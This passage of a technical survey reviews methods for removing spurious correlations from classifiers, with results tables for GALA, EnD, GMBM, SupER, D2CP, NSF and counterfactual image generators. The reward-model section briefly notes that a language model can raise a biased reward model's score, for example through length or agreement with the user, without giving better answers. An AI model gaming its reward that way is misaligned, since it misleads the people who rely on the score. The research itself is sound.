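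GALA gets this from an assistant model. It trains the assistant normally, separates the graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it misclassifies, and looks for a subgraph that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. This works if the assistant relied on the spurious subgraph. If the assistant relied entirely on the causal subgraph, that subgraph would look unstable instead. The proof for GALA therefore includes a condition on how the groups differ.

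Chen and colleagues tested GALA on four artificial datasets with three classes. CIGA, their earlier method, favours the piece that graphs with the same label have most in common.

| Causal strength | Spurious strength | Standard | DisC | CIGA | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77.33% | 60.47% | 84.03% | 84.27% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 75.65% | 54.29% | 83.21% | 83.65% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 51.37% | 45.06% | 57.87% | 76.42% |
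| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42.73% | 39.42% | 43.62% | 72.50% |

GALA did well whether the causal or the spurious piece was stronger. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because no two of these datasets have the same strengths swapped, such as 0.8 and 0.9 in one and 0.9 and 0.8 in the other. The two pieces are also different kinds of graph, and one kind may be easier for a network to learn.

DisC should have done well in the last two rows, where the spurious piece is stronger, but it scored below standard training in all four rows. Its results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 8 to 18 points. On coloured digit graphs, where the bias is in the node features, DisC scored 50.26%, standard training 21.56% and GALA 68.94%.

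### A guarantee for reward models

With suitable extra information, a split between causal and spurious features can come with a guarantee. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves one for reward models, which score the answers of language models. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, and developers then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned to prefer long answers or answers that agree with the user, the language model can raise its score without giving better answers.

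The main theorem requires a surrogate S, an observed quantity that represents the bias, such as the length of an answer. It makes the following assumptions:

- An invertible function turns hidden variables Z into the text, so the text determines their values.
- Z consists of spurious variables Z_S, which depend on S, and bias-free variables Z_C, the largest set that is independent of S.
- S affects the spurious variables in a sufficiently rich way. For any set A of hidden values with nonzero size, if membership in A depends on Z_S, then the probability of A differs between at least two values of S.
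- The learned model has the same structure and reproduces the joint distribution of the text and S.

Under these assumptions, the learned vector Ẑ_C is an invertible function of the true Z_C, so it contains all the information in Z_C and none from Z_S. Ng and colleagues call this subspace identifiability. The individual factors inside Ẑ_C may still be mixed, but separating causal from bias information doesn't require untangling them. The proof is by contradiction. If Ẑ_C depended on Z_S, the probability of some event defined by Ẑ_C would change with S, but the distribution of Ẑ_C must be the same for every value of S.

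The definition of "bias-free" makes this guarantee less useful for strongly biased data. In Colored MNIST with colour as S, the digit's shape is correlated with colour, so it belongs to Z_S. The theorem would then guarantee recovery of features such as stroke thickness, but not of the shape that determines the label. Likewise, if more accurate answers tend to be longer, using length as S would put accuracy among the spurious variables.

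Another theorem replaces the surrogate with several human labellers. It assumes that each labeller's score is a linear function of some of the hidden variables, and that both the texts and the labellers' weights vary enough. The method can then recover the variables that all the labellers share. These are the bias-free variables if every labeller uses all the bias-free variables and no spurious variable influences every labeller. For example, if all the labellers preferred long answers, the method would treat length as bias-free.

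The experiments test only the version with a surrogate. On artificial data with known hidden variables, the true and learned bias-free variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. For text, Ng and colleagues built two biased datasets. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right" tended to accompany correct answers. The other consisted of shoe reviews to classify, and its positive training reviews mentioned colour while the negative ones mentioned size. They then varied these associations in the test data and recorded the lowest accuracy across the levels of association.

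| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47% | 31% |
| CRM, an earlier method with an invariance penalty | 54% | 34% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |
| Trained on the learned bias-free part | 63% | 60% |

An ablation on the shoe reviews compared reward models trained on each part of the learned representation. The bias measure is zero when the reward model does not rely on the concept.

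| Input to the reward model | Lowest accuracy | Average bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-free part | 60% | 0.15 |
| Spurious part | 53% | 0.40 |
| Both parts | 55% | 0.42 |

The reward model trained on only the bias-free part had the best accuracy and by far the lowest bias, so the split did remove information that the model would otherwise have misused. But dropping the spurious part accounted for only 5 points of the gain in accuracy over the standard model. A reward model trained on both parts already scored 55%, compared with 31% for the standard one.

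The separation was probably also incomplete. A reward model that used only the colour and size cues should do far worse than chance when their association with the label reverses, but the model trained on the spurious part never fell below 53%. That part therefore seems to have kept some information about whether a review was positive.

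## What extra information can replace the assumption that bias is learned first?

We cannot tell from biased data alone which features are causal, so a method that doesn't rely on the order of learning needs another source of information. Researchers have tried labels for the bias, a broader category that contains all the classes, concepts from an image generator, and the positions of samples in a trained network's representation. Bias labels and broader categories add outside knowledge. Image generators and sample positions add less, and the methods that use them still assume that the bias is the easiest or strongest feature for a network.

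### Labels for the bias

If every training image is labeled with its bias feature, a method doesn't have to guess it. *EnD* (Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto, 2021) uses such labels without a second branch. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss, both based on the cosine of the angle between two images' representation vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

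- The disentangling term is the average size of the cosine over pairs with the same bias value. Lowering it pushes images of the same colour towards perpendicular vectors.
- The entangling term is 1 minus the average cosine over pairs with the same label but different bias values. Lowering it pulls a red zero and a blue zero together.

On Biased MNIST with 99.9% aligned images, EnD raised accuracy on the unbiased test set from 10.4% to 52.3%, compared with 22.7% for ReBias. With 99% aligned images, it raised accuracy from 89.1% to 96.0%.

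When almost all red images are zeros, the disentangling term mostly pushes red zeros apart, while the classification loss pulls them together. The entangling term helped more when the terms were tested separately, but it needs two images with the same label and different bias values. If 0.1% of the images conflict, about 77% of random batches of 256 contain no conflicting image, and therefore no such pair. The term has no effect if the training set contains no conflicting images.

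*Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) addresses several known biases at once, because suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. Its method, GMBM, first exposes the biases and then makes the network less sensitive to them.

In the first stage, a separate encoder for each known bias learns to predict that bias and produces a vector b_j. The main network produces a vector h, and the model adds them together:

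h′ = h + Σ α_j b_j.

The weights α_j add up to 1 and are larger for bias vectors that point in a similar direction to h. The classifier predicts the label from h′.

Dwivedi and colleagues argue that supplying the bias vectors helps remove the bias because the classifier learns to discount them. But this stage's loss doesn't penalise using the vectors, and on biased data using them lowers the loss. More likely, the bias vectors are already enough to classify the aligned images, so those images have small losses and the main network learns mostly from the conflicting ones, much as it would if harder images were given more weight.

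In the second stage, the classifier receives only h. The bias encoders, now frozen, supply the directions to avoid. For each bias, the method takes the part of b_j that is perpendicular to h,

l_j = b_j − (h · b_j / ‖h‖²) h,

and trains the main network on

L = CE + λ Σ (∇_h CE · l_j)², with λ = 0.01.

The product in brackets is the rate at which the loss changes as h moves in the bias direction. If it is zero, a small step in that direction makes no difference. After training, only the main network and its classifier remain.

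Dwivedi and colleagues describe the result as provable invariance, which is too strong. The penalty covers only small changes to the training images, and training balances it against the classification loss. The penalty also shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, because the gradient of cross-entropy approaches zero as that label's probability approaches 1. A network that confidently classifies aligned images by colour therefore incurs almost no penalty on them.

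GMBM still did better than the earlier methods in the comparison, including the strongest, BAdd, which also handles several biases. In FB-CMNIST, the colours of the digit and the background are both correlated with the label. The CelebA and COCO tasks are to recognise gender, with make-up and nearby objects as the biases.

| Test | Standard | EnD | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB-CMNIST, 90% bias, unbiased test | 82.5% | 82.5% | 95.6% | 96.1% |
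| FB-CMNIST, 95% bias, unbiased test | 57.9% | 57.5% | 89.0% | 91.5% |
| FB-CMNIST, 99% bias, unbiased test | 25.5% | 25.7% | 69.5% | 74.6% |
| CelebA, conflicting on lipstick | 89.1% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| CelebA, conflicting on heavy make-up | 84.7% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| COCO, conflicting on sports objects | 64.6% | 71.0% | 77.8% | 83.9% |

EnD, which has a single bias label per image, did no better than standard training on the digits with two biases.

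GMBM assumes that each bias has a label and that the network can separate it from the task. Dwivedi and colleagues measured how much each model's predictions exaggerate the link between gender and the bias attributes in the test data. GMBM reduced this score from 0.84 to 0.10 on COCO, but only from 0.37 to 0.35 on CelebA. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that gender remains partly entangled with make-up, so the second assumption may not fully hold for that attribute. The method also does not protect against a bias that nobody has labelled.

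### A broader category of the label

If every waterbird in a training set is on water and every landbird is on land, the labels could describe either the birds or the backgrounds. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that naming the broader category the classes belong to, which they call the superclass, can settle which task people meant. If the superclass is "bird", the background is irrelevant. This requires one word for the whole dataset instead of a bias label for each image.

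Their method, SupER, uses the word to decide what goes into each half of the representation:

1. An encoder turns the image into a vector with two parts, z_rel and z_irr, for information that is relevant or irrelevant to the superclass. A decoder reconstructs the image from both, and a penalty encourages the coordinates to vary independently.
2. CLIP compares the image with the text "a bird". From its gradients, the method computes an attribution map, a picture that marks how much each region contributed to the match.
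3. Two classifiers predict the label, one from each part, and the method computes an attribution map for each.
4. The loss pushes the map for z_rel towards CLIP's map, and the map for z_irr towards its complement, 1 minus CLIP's map.
5. At test time, only the classifier for z_rel makes predictions.

CLIP has its own biases. When Liu and colleagues used it directly to tell waterbirds from landbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 41.6%. SupER, however, gives CLIP the same text for every image, so the text only helps locate the bird and cannot reveal its class.

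SupER also encourages the remaining classifier to spread its weights over many bird features. Liu and colleagues justify both choices with a linear model in which two features have correlation ρ in training and none in testing. If people know which feature determines the label, adding the other only increases the error. With equal variances and ρ = 0.95, the excess error from using both is 2/(1 − 0.95²), or about 20, times that from using the causal feature alone. If either feature might be the causal one, using both is safer because the resulting error shrinks as the data grow, whereas the error from choosing the wrong one does not.

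The table shows worst-group accuracy on two versions of Waterbirds. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, uses bias labels to give more weight to the group with the highest loss.

| Method | 95% aligned | 100% aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 79.1% | 61.5% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.4% | 61.3% |
| Group DRO, with bias labels | 87.2% | 56.5% |
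| SupER | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Standard, backgrounds removed | 85.6% | 83.0% |

When the training set included some conflicting images, SupER did slightly worse than Just Train Twice. When it included none, SupER led by 18 points and did almost as well as a network that never saw a background. Methods that reweight samples then have no conflicting images to upweight, and bias labels don't help because each one repeats the class label. SupER had some help from the validation set, which contains all four combinations of bird and background. Liu and colleagues stopped training when worst-group accuracy on that set peaked.

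SupER depends heavily on the choice of word. Replacing "bird" with "animal" lowered worst-group accuracy by 29.2 points on the 95% version and 44.8 on the 100% version, which put SupER below standard training on both. "Waterfowl" and "songbird", which each cover only some of the birds, lowered it by less than 3 points. The wording matters because it changes which parts of the image CLIP attends to, so an accurate word can still give poor guidance.

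SupER also assumes that the bias lies outside the superclass. In BFFHQ, age and gender are both features of a human face, so the word "human" cannot separate them. SupER scored 62.8% on the conflicting faces, about the same as Learning from Failure. For such cases, Liu and colleagues combined SupER with Just Train Twice. On CelebA, the combination reached 83.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with 80.7% for Just Train Twice alone, but it again assumes that a network's early errors reveal the bias.

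### Concepts found by a generative model

*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for the bias among concepts learned by a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Other methods use diffusion models to make counterfactual images, but this one uses a diffusion model to describe the images already in the dataset. An encoder breaks each image into a small set of concepts, and the diffusion model has to reconstruct the image from them. On faces, changing one concept changed the apparent gender while mostly preserving pose and other details.

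The method, D2CP, then has to decide which concepts are spurious:

1. It trains a linear classifier to predict the label from the concepts, using the biased data.
2. Within each class, it keeps the images that this classifier labels most confidently and averages each concept over them.
3. It scores each concept by how strongly its average pushes the classifier towards one class or the other.
4. It selects the concepts that score highly in both classes and uses them to give every image an estimated bias label.

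The scores show which concepts the classifier relies on but don't establish whether those concepts are spurious. Zhao and colleagues assume, much as Nam and colleagues did, that the cues a classifier learns easily are the bias. If the task were to name the colour of a digit, the procedure would probably select colour as the bias, even though colour would be the correct cue. The generator only makes the candidates easier for people to inspect.

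The estimated bias labels are also least accurate for the rarest group in the training set, where they matter most. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as the bias, that group is blond men. The method recovered the correct gender for only 50.3% of them, compared with 98.7% of blond women.

### Null-space projection

D2CP next trains two branches, one to predict the class and one to predict the estimated bias label. Both use the same frozen image network, but each learns its own prompts, which are a few extra input vectors that change what the network extracts. D2CP separates the branches by removing from each branch's features the directions that the other branch's classifier uses.

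This operation is called null-space projection. The null space of a classifier's weights is the set of vectors that those weights map to zero, so a vector in it tells the classifier nothing. For a single direction w of length 1, the projection is

h̃ = h − (w · h) w.

Suppose a representation has two coordinates, shape and colour, each either 1 or −1. A bias classifier that uses only colour has w = (0, 1). An image at h = (1, 1) has w · h = 1, so the projection gives (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), which keeps the shape coordinate and sets the colour coordinate to 0.

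Now suppose that the classifier also uses shape, with w = (0.6, 0.8). This is likely in biased data, because shape helps to predict colour when the colour signal is noisy. For the same image,

w · h = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and h̃ = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12).

The table gives the results for all four kinds of image.

| Image | Before | After removing (0, 1) | After removing (0.6, 0.8) |
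|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, aligned | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.16, −0.12) |
| Class A, conflicting | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.12, −0.84) |
| Class B, conflicting | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.12, 0.84) |
| Class B, aligned | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.16, 0.12) |

In the last column, the aligned images of the two classes are only 0.4 apart, compared with 2 after the clean projection, so a little noise would mix them up. Colour still affects where an image lies. With w = (0.8, 0.6), no threshold on the remaining line would separate the classes.

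*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) identifies this as a general problem with projecting out an estimated bias, and proposes estimating the task and bias directions together. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) instead use an oblique projection, which moves vectors along a slanted path rather than the shortest one. They choose the path so that the representation keeps its covariance with the label, but no linear classifier can predict the unwanted concept from it. On biased data, making the concept unpredictable in this way resembles the plain independence that Funke and colleagues found harmful.

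D2CP projects both ways, removing each classifier's directions from the other branch. If the class classifier uses only (1, 0), removing that direction from the bias branch leaves only colour. The bias classifier then has to use (0, 1), which is the clean case. But this works only to the extent that the class classifier is already free of colour. It also assumes that a direction represents the same feature in both branches, although their different prompts produce different vectors. Each projection removes at most two directions, so other copies of the bias can remain.

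Finally, D2CP applies group DRO with the estimated bias labels. It adds a second set of estimated groups from XRM, an earlier method that infers groups from the behaviour of trained networks. The table shows how worst-group accuracy changed as Zhao and colleagues added these parts. In MetaShift, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. Their version of Colored MNIST has two digit classes and two colours.

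| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% | 9.4% |
| Mined labels | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% | 87.2% |
| Mined labels and projection | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% | 88.4% |
| Mined labels and XRM | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| All three | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 92.0% |

In the comparison, the full method scored higher than every earlier method that trains without bias labels. The published scores for XRM alone were 88.1% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA. However, most baseline figures come from the original papers, whose networks and settings may differ.

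Projection contributed less than the mined labels. Without XRM, it lowered accuracy on Waterbirds and MetaShift, though both drops were within the variation between runs. With XRM, it added 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 2.9 on CelebA and less than 1 on the other two datasets. In the version without XRM, replacing the mined labels with the true ones raised accuracy from 83.3% to 90.4% on Waterbirds, but only from 88.7% to 89.8% on CelebA.

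### The geometry of the samples

NSF (neutralizing spurious features), the method of *Let Samples Speak*, uses the positions of samples in an ordinary trained network's representation. If background dominates that representation, waterbirds on water cluster near the average waterbird, while waterbirds on land lie far from it and closer to the average landbird. NSF treats such misplaced samples as bias-conflicting.

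The theory behind it uses a simple model in which each sample is a vector

x = (B·a, y, noise).

Here y is the label (1 or −1), and a is the bias feature, which equals y with probability ρ. B is the strength of the bias relative to the causal feature. The average of class y is then ((2ρ − 1)·B·y, y, 0).

If ρ = 0.95, B = 2 and we ignore the noise, the average waterbird is at (1.8, 1) and the average landbird is at (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 3.8² = 14.44 to the waterbird average and 0.2² + 2² = 4.04 to the landbird average, so NSF detects it. If B were 1, the same bird would be at (−1, 1) and the averages at (0.9, 1) and (−0.9, −1). Its squared distance would be 3.61 to the waterbird average and 4.01 to the landbird average, so NSF would miss it.

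In general, the rule separates the two groups perfectly in this model if

(2ρ − 1)·B² > 1.

The bias has to be only 5% stronger than the causal feature at ρ = 0.95, but 41% stronger at ρ = 0.75 and more than twice as strong at ρ = 0.6. This requirement is close to Fazla and Hashemi's condition for early errors to reveal conflicting samples. NSF still requires a bias that a network would probably learn first, even though it doesn't require observing the order of learning.

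Once it has the groups, NSF removes the bias in three steps:

1. It averages the two groups within each class, giving each equal weight however rare it is. In the example, the averages (2, 1) and (−2, 1) combine to (0, 1), and the bias coordinate cancels out.
2. It learns to shrink or shift each coordinate of the representation so that all samples of a class move towards this balanced average. Coordinates that carry the bias shrink towards a constant.
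3. It trains a new classifier on the adjusted vectors, drawing equally from the two groups.

The encoder stays frozen, so these steps take seconds. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the bias is negation words. The task in CivilComments is to decide whether a comment is toxic, and the bias is mentions of demographic groups. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays.

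| Dataset | Standard | Just Train Twice | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 84.3% |
| MultiNLI | 68.1% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 69.3% | 79.5% |
| CheXpert | 31.2% | 60.4% | 70.2% |

Finding the right groups was essential. When the researchers replaced these groups with random ones on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 74.0%, hardly better than standard training.

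NSF learned its adjustment from the validation set rather than the training set. It used no bias labels from that set, but in Waterbirds half of the validation images in each class show the bird against the other class's usual background, compared with 5% of the waterbird images in training. Someone with only biased data would not have such a balanced sample. But this balance doesn't explain the gain on CelebA, where blond men make up about 1% of both sets.

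*Let Samples Speak* acknowledges that NSF may not work for weaker biases. But NSF has an advantage over the two-branch method when there is no bias to find. If the task is to name a digit's colour and the labels are correct, no sample should lie near the wrong average, and NSF leaves classes with no such samples out of the adjustment.

Wrong labels remove this advantage. In MCOLOR, the dataset of Lin and colleagues in which colour is causal, a mislabelled image would lie near the average of the other class. NSF would therefore treat colour as spurious and remove it, which would be right for CMNIST but not for MCOLOR.

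## Can counterfactual samples be made as images?

Feature swapping produces vectors, which people can't check by eye to see whether they describe a blue zero. Other methods make counterfactual samples as images, such as a blue zero or a waterbird in a forest, and train the classifier on those. Making images takes more work than shuffling the vectors in a batch, because it requires an image generator, an editing tool or hand-drawn outlines. But people can inspect the images and discard bad ones, and the images can train any classifier. A successful edit to an image also changes every copy of the bias feature in the representation, including copies that a split into z_c and z_b would miss.

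### Composing an image from separate parts

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, divide the work of generating an image among three networks. One draws the object's shape as a mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Another fills the frame with the object's texture f, and the third paints a background b without the object. A fixed formula combines them:

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b,

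where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Each network receives a class label. If all three receive "cat", the result is an ordinary cat. With different labels, the same networks can produce a cat's shape with an elephant's texture in front of a third class's usual background. The 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, allow a billion such combinations.

Training has to stop each network from drawing more than its part. For ImageNet, all three start as copies of BigGAN, an existing generator that draws a picture of a requested class. They receive the same label and random noise as an unmodified BigGAN, and their combined image has to match its picture. Each part also has its own loss:

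- **Shape:** A pretrained network that finds the most prominent object extracts the mask. The loss pushes each pixel towards 0 or 1 and penalises masks that are nearly all object or all background.
- **Texture:** The model cuts patches from the places where the mask is strongest and arranges them in a grid, which the texture network learns to imitate. The patches keep local details such as eyes but lose the outline.
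- **Background:** The loss lowers the object's prominence until the object shrinks and disappears, and the network learns to fill the gap.

A model can generate realistic images without separating their parts. When Sauer and Geiger removed the texture loss, the Inception score, a common measure of image quality, rose from 130.2 to 198.4, close to BigGAN's 202.9. But the mask had spread over almost the whole frame, so the texture network was generating the whole image by itself.

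For digits, the networks need no pretraining, and a layer that shuffles patches keeps the digit's shape out of the texture. The classifier trains on real and generated images, using the label given to the shape network as the target for each generated image. The table gives accuracy on test images in which only shape matches the label. In the double-colored version, the digit's colour and the background's colour both correlate with the label in training. Wildlife MNIST uses textures instead of colours.

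| Training images | Colored MNIST | Double-colored MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Original and ordinary generated images | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Original and counterfactual images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Ordinary generated images hardly helped, so the improvement came from breaking the correlation rather than from having more data.

On ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger gave one network three classifiers, each trained to predict the label of one part, and averaged their log-probabilities. The combined accuracy was 73.98%, compared with 76.13% for a standard network. They also measured how much accuracy falls when an object moves from a background typical of its class to a random one. The drop shrank from 7.3 to 3.3 points, mostly because accuracy on typical backgrounds fell from 86.2% to 83.4%. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 78.9%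 to 80.1%.

Sauer and Geiger's design also assumes that the causal structure is known. They acknowledge that the formula fails for scenes with several objects and for medical images without a clear foreground. It also would not help with overlapping features such as age and gender in BFFHQ.

### Editing a region that people have marked

If people mark where the object is, no network has to learn the separation. Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, use such marks to make two new images from each original. One keeps the object, replaces the background and retains the label y. The other removes the object, fills the hole and gets the label "not y". The loss on this second image is

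−log(1 − p_y),

where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the original class. If the bird is gone and the classifier still gives "waterbird" a probability of 90%, the loss is 2.30. At 10%, it is 0.11.

The choice of filling makes a large difference. Chang and colleagues tested several fillings on Waterbirds, whose flipped test images show each bird against the other class's background.

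| Images added to training | Usual background | Flipped background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Bird removed, its pixels shuffled | 98.1% | 71.7% |
| Bird removed, hole filled by a generative network | 95.2% | 85.6% |
| Background replaced by random noise | 98.4% | 80.7% |
| Both of the previous two | 94.8% | 89.6% |

Shuffling the bird's pixels made the classifier worse, perhaps because the bird's colours remain in an image labelled as not containing it. Also penalising the classifier's sensitivity to pixels outside the marked region raised the best result to 90.6%.

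Accuracy on usual backgrounds may be lower because, with only two classes, "not a waterbird" means "landbird". The loss therefore treats an empty lake as an example of a landbird, which reverses the correlation instead of just removing it.

The gains were smaller on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. At locations not in the training data, using both kinds of edit together raised the score from 70.2 to 72.3, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. The generative network that filled the holes had not been trained on such photographs.

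Marking objects can be expensive, although Chang and colleagues suggest that pretrained segmentation models could do some of the marking. Their method doesn't require anyone to know what the bias is, as long as it lies outside the marked region. If the causal and bias features share pixels, people have to identify the bias and design edits for it, for example by adding blue images that contain no digit.

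### Finding the region from attribution scores

HosseiniNoohdani, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, replace the hand-drawn marks with an attribution map from an ordinary trained network, though such maps are not always reliable. Their method works as follows:

1. In each batch, it selects the images with the lowest loss, most of which are bias-aligned.
2. It hides the lowest-scoring pixels of each image in growing portions until the loss rises sharply. The pixels visible just before that point form the predictive region.
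3. It joins the predictive region of one image to the remaining region of an image from another class, and fills any gaps with the batch's average colour.
4. It retrains only the network's last layer, on the original and combined images.

The map locates what the network used, which may be either the causal or the spurious part. On Waterbirds, the scores were higher on the bird than on the background. On Dominoes, which pairs a photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten zero or one, they were higher on the digit, which is the spurious part. Mistaking the spurious part for the causal one could give a landbird on water the label "waterbird", which would strengthen the bias. HosseiniNoohdani and colleagues therefore train one version under each assumption and keep the one with the higher worst-group accuracy on validation data. This choice relies on bias labels in the validation data, which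 provide the information that biased training data lack.

HosseiniNoohdani and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 92.3% on Waterbirds, from 72.8% to 89.2% on Dominoes and from 61.3% to 78.3% on MetaShift. On CelebA it raised accuracy from 41.7% to 81.9%, but CnC, an earlier method that also used bias labels only for validation, reached 88.8%. They designed their method for biases in a separate part of the image. In CelebA, hair volume is also correlated with the hair-colour label, and no mask can separate hair from its volume.

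### Editing one concept and decoding the result

Features that overlap in an image may still have different directions in a representation. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, edit the representation along one direction and then turn it back into an image. Their method, DiDAE, uses a frozen encoder such as CLIP and trains a diffusion model to reconstruct images from the encoder's vectors. Running the diffusion process backwards on the original image produces a second code, which carries details that the vector doesn't specify. The output should therefore be an edited version of the same image rather than a new one.

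The directions come from a dictionary, in which each direction v_k ideally represents one concept. To find edits that change a classifier's decision, Bender and Morik approximate the classifier by a linear score wᵀz and move the vector z to

z′ = z − 2 (wᵀz / wᵀv_k) v_k.

Multiplying both sides by wᵀ gives wᵀz′ = −wᵀz, so the score keeps its size but changes sign. If wᵀz = 1 and wᵀv_k = 0.5, the vector moves 4 units along v_k. If wᵀv_k = 0.05, it moves 40 units and probably ends up far from the vector of any real image.

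The January 2026 method had this weakness. The expanded October 2026 version, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, instead moves the coordinate for v_k to its highest or lowest value in a set of validation images. Some edits then fail to change the classifier's decision, but none moves that coordinate outside its observed range.

### How does a teacher turn edits into training data?

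An edit that changes the classifier's decision is not automatically a useful training example. If it turned dark hair blond, the decision should change. Both versions of DiDAE therefore use counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds a teacher to judge the edits:

1. The generator edits a training image so that the classifier's prediction should change.
2. The teacher compares the two images and decides whether the causal feature changed.
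3. If it did, the procedure discards the edited image.
4. If it didn't, the edited image enters the training set with the original label.
5. The classifier trains further on the enlarged set.

Suppose a classifier for blond hair relies on gender. The generator turns a dark-haired man into a dark-haired woman, and the classifier changes its prediction to "blond". The teacher sees that the hair is still dark, so the new image is added to the training data with the label "not blond".

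In the tests by Bender and Morik, the bias feature matched the label in 98% of the training images. They averaged accuracy equally over the combinations of label and bias value. In Square, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the background's brightness is the bias. Accuracy on Square rose from 51.1% to 91.9%, while Group DRO, which uses bias labels, reached 61.3%. For blond hair, accuracy rose only from 74.3% to 78.3%, and a method that retrains the last layer with bias labels reached 77.5%.

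The October version reports gain, the share of the remaining error that the correction removes:

gain = (A_after − A_before) / (1 − A_before),

where A is the same average accuracy. The table compares DiDAE with SCE, the strongest of the slower methods, which searches for each edit by repeated optimisation. Camelyon17 consists of tissue images in which the hospital is correlated with the presence of a tumour.

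| Dataset | DiDAE, images per second | SCE, images per second | DiDAE, gain | SCE, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 47.8 | 0.02 | 77.0% | 90.6% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 14.3 | 0.02 | 35.5% | 23.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 35.0% | 22.2% |

DiDAE was between 17 and about 2,400 times as fast. SCE produced better training examples on Square, where the two features occupy separate areas. DiDAE's lead on Camelyon17 is uncertain because its gain varied by 10 points between runs and SCE was run only once.

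The teacher in these comparisons was a classifier trained without the artificial bias. Someone with only biased data would not have such a classifier. A person can judge the images instead, but judging every image is slow. The person can instead judge each direction once, from a collage of examples. With ten directions, five classifiers to correct and 100 edits per direction for each classifier, this takes 10 judgements instead of 5,000.

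The dictionaries often contained extra information too. The one for CelebA used attribute labels, and the encoder for Square was trained on the true brightness and position values. A test on photographs of crocodiles and lizards, where the surroundings were the source of bias, used a public dictionary with no such labels. Average accuracy in that test rose from 57% to 64%, again with an unbiased classifier as the teacher.

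Seeing the edits also helped people find biases they had not suspected. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, a search through a public dictionary of 6,144 directions showed that a classifier for freight and passenger cars relied on rail tracks, a shortcut nobody had reported before. People could also use the images to correct misleading names. The direction an automatic tool had named "tracks" represented a central view down a receding track. After a person marked the direction as spurious, the correction raised average accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

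Decoding the edited vectors into images also helped rule out misleading results. For a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats, editing the direction named "hertfordshire" changed the predicted decision for 309 vectors. Only four of the resulting images both changed the real classifier's decision and showed the intended change when encoded again.

### What if the generator changes both features?

The main objection to all these methods is that a generator can learn the same bias as a classifier. If every zero in its training data is red, it has no examples of zeros in other colours to learn from. Sauer and Geiger showed this with a standard disentangling autoencoder, which could not produce green zeros after training only on red ones. On CelebA, an older diffusion autoencoder that makes one kind of edit per classifier changed hair colour, gender and make-up together. Ciranni and colleagues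 rely on this tendency when they use generated images to train a biased network.

The harm this does depends on how the edited images get their labels. Suppose an edit meant to turn a red zero blue also turns it into a seven. A procedure that automatically keeps the label "zero" adds a wrongly labelled image to the training data, while a teacher who checks each image discards it and loses only one example. But if every edit changes both features, the teacher discards everything and the classifier doesn't improve.

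Judging whole directions misses more mistakes. The "tracks" edits often removed the car entirely, and the classifier classified the empty track as a freight car. If the original showed a passenger car, such an image could return to training with that label.

The methods use knowledge from outside the biased dataset, which makes an edit less likely to change both features. For ImageNet, Sauer and Geiger used an object-finding network trained on a separate set of about 10,500 images. CLIP was trained on a much larger collection, in which the correlation may be weaker. Chang and colleagues rely on marked regions. However, an outside model may have biases of its own.

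### How accurate do counterfactual pairs have to be?

Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, reply that a small number of imperfect pairs can be enough. Their method, Noisy Counterfactual Matching, uses pairs of inputs x and x′ that should differ only in spurious features. A classifier that ignores those features gives both inputs the same score. For a linear classifier with weights θ, this means

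θᵀ(x − x′) = 0.

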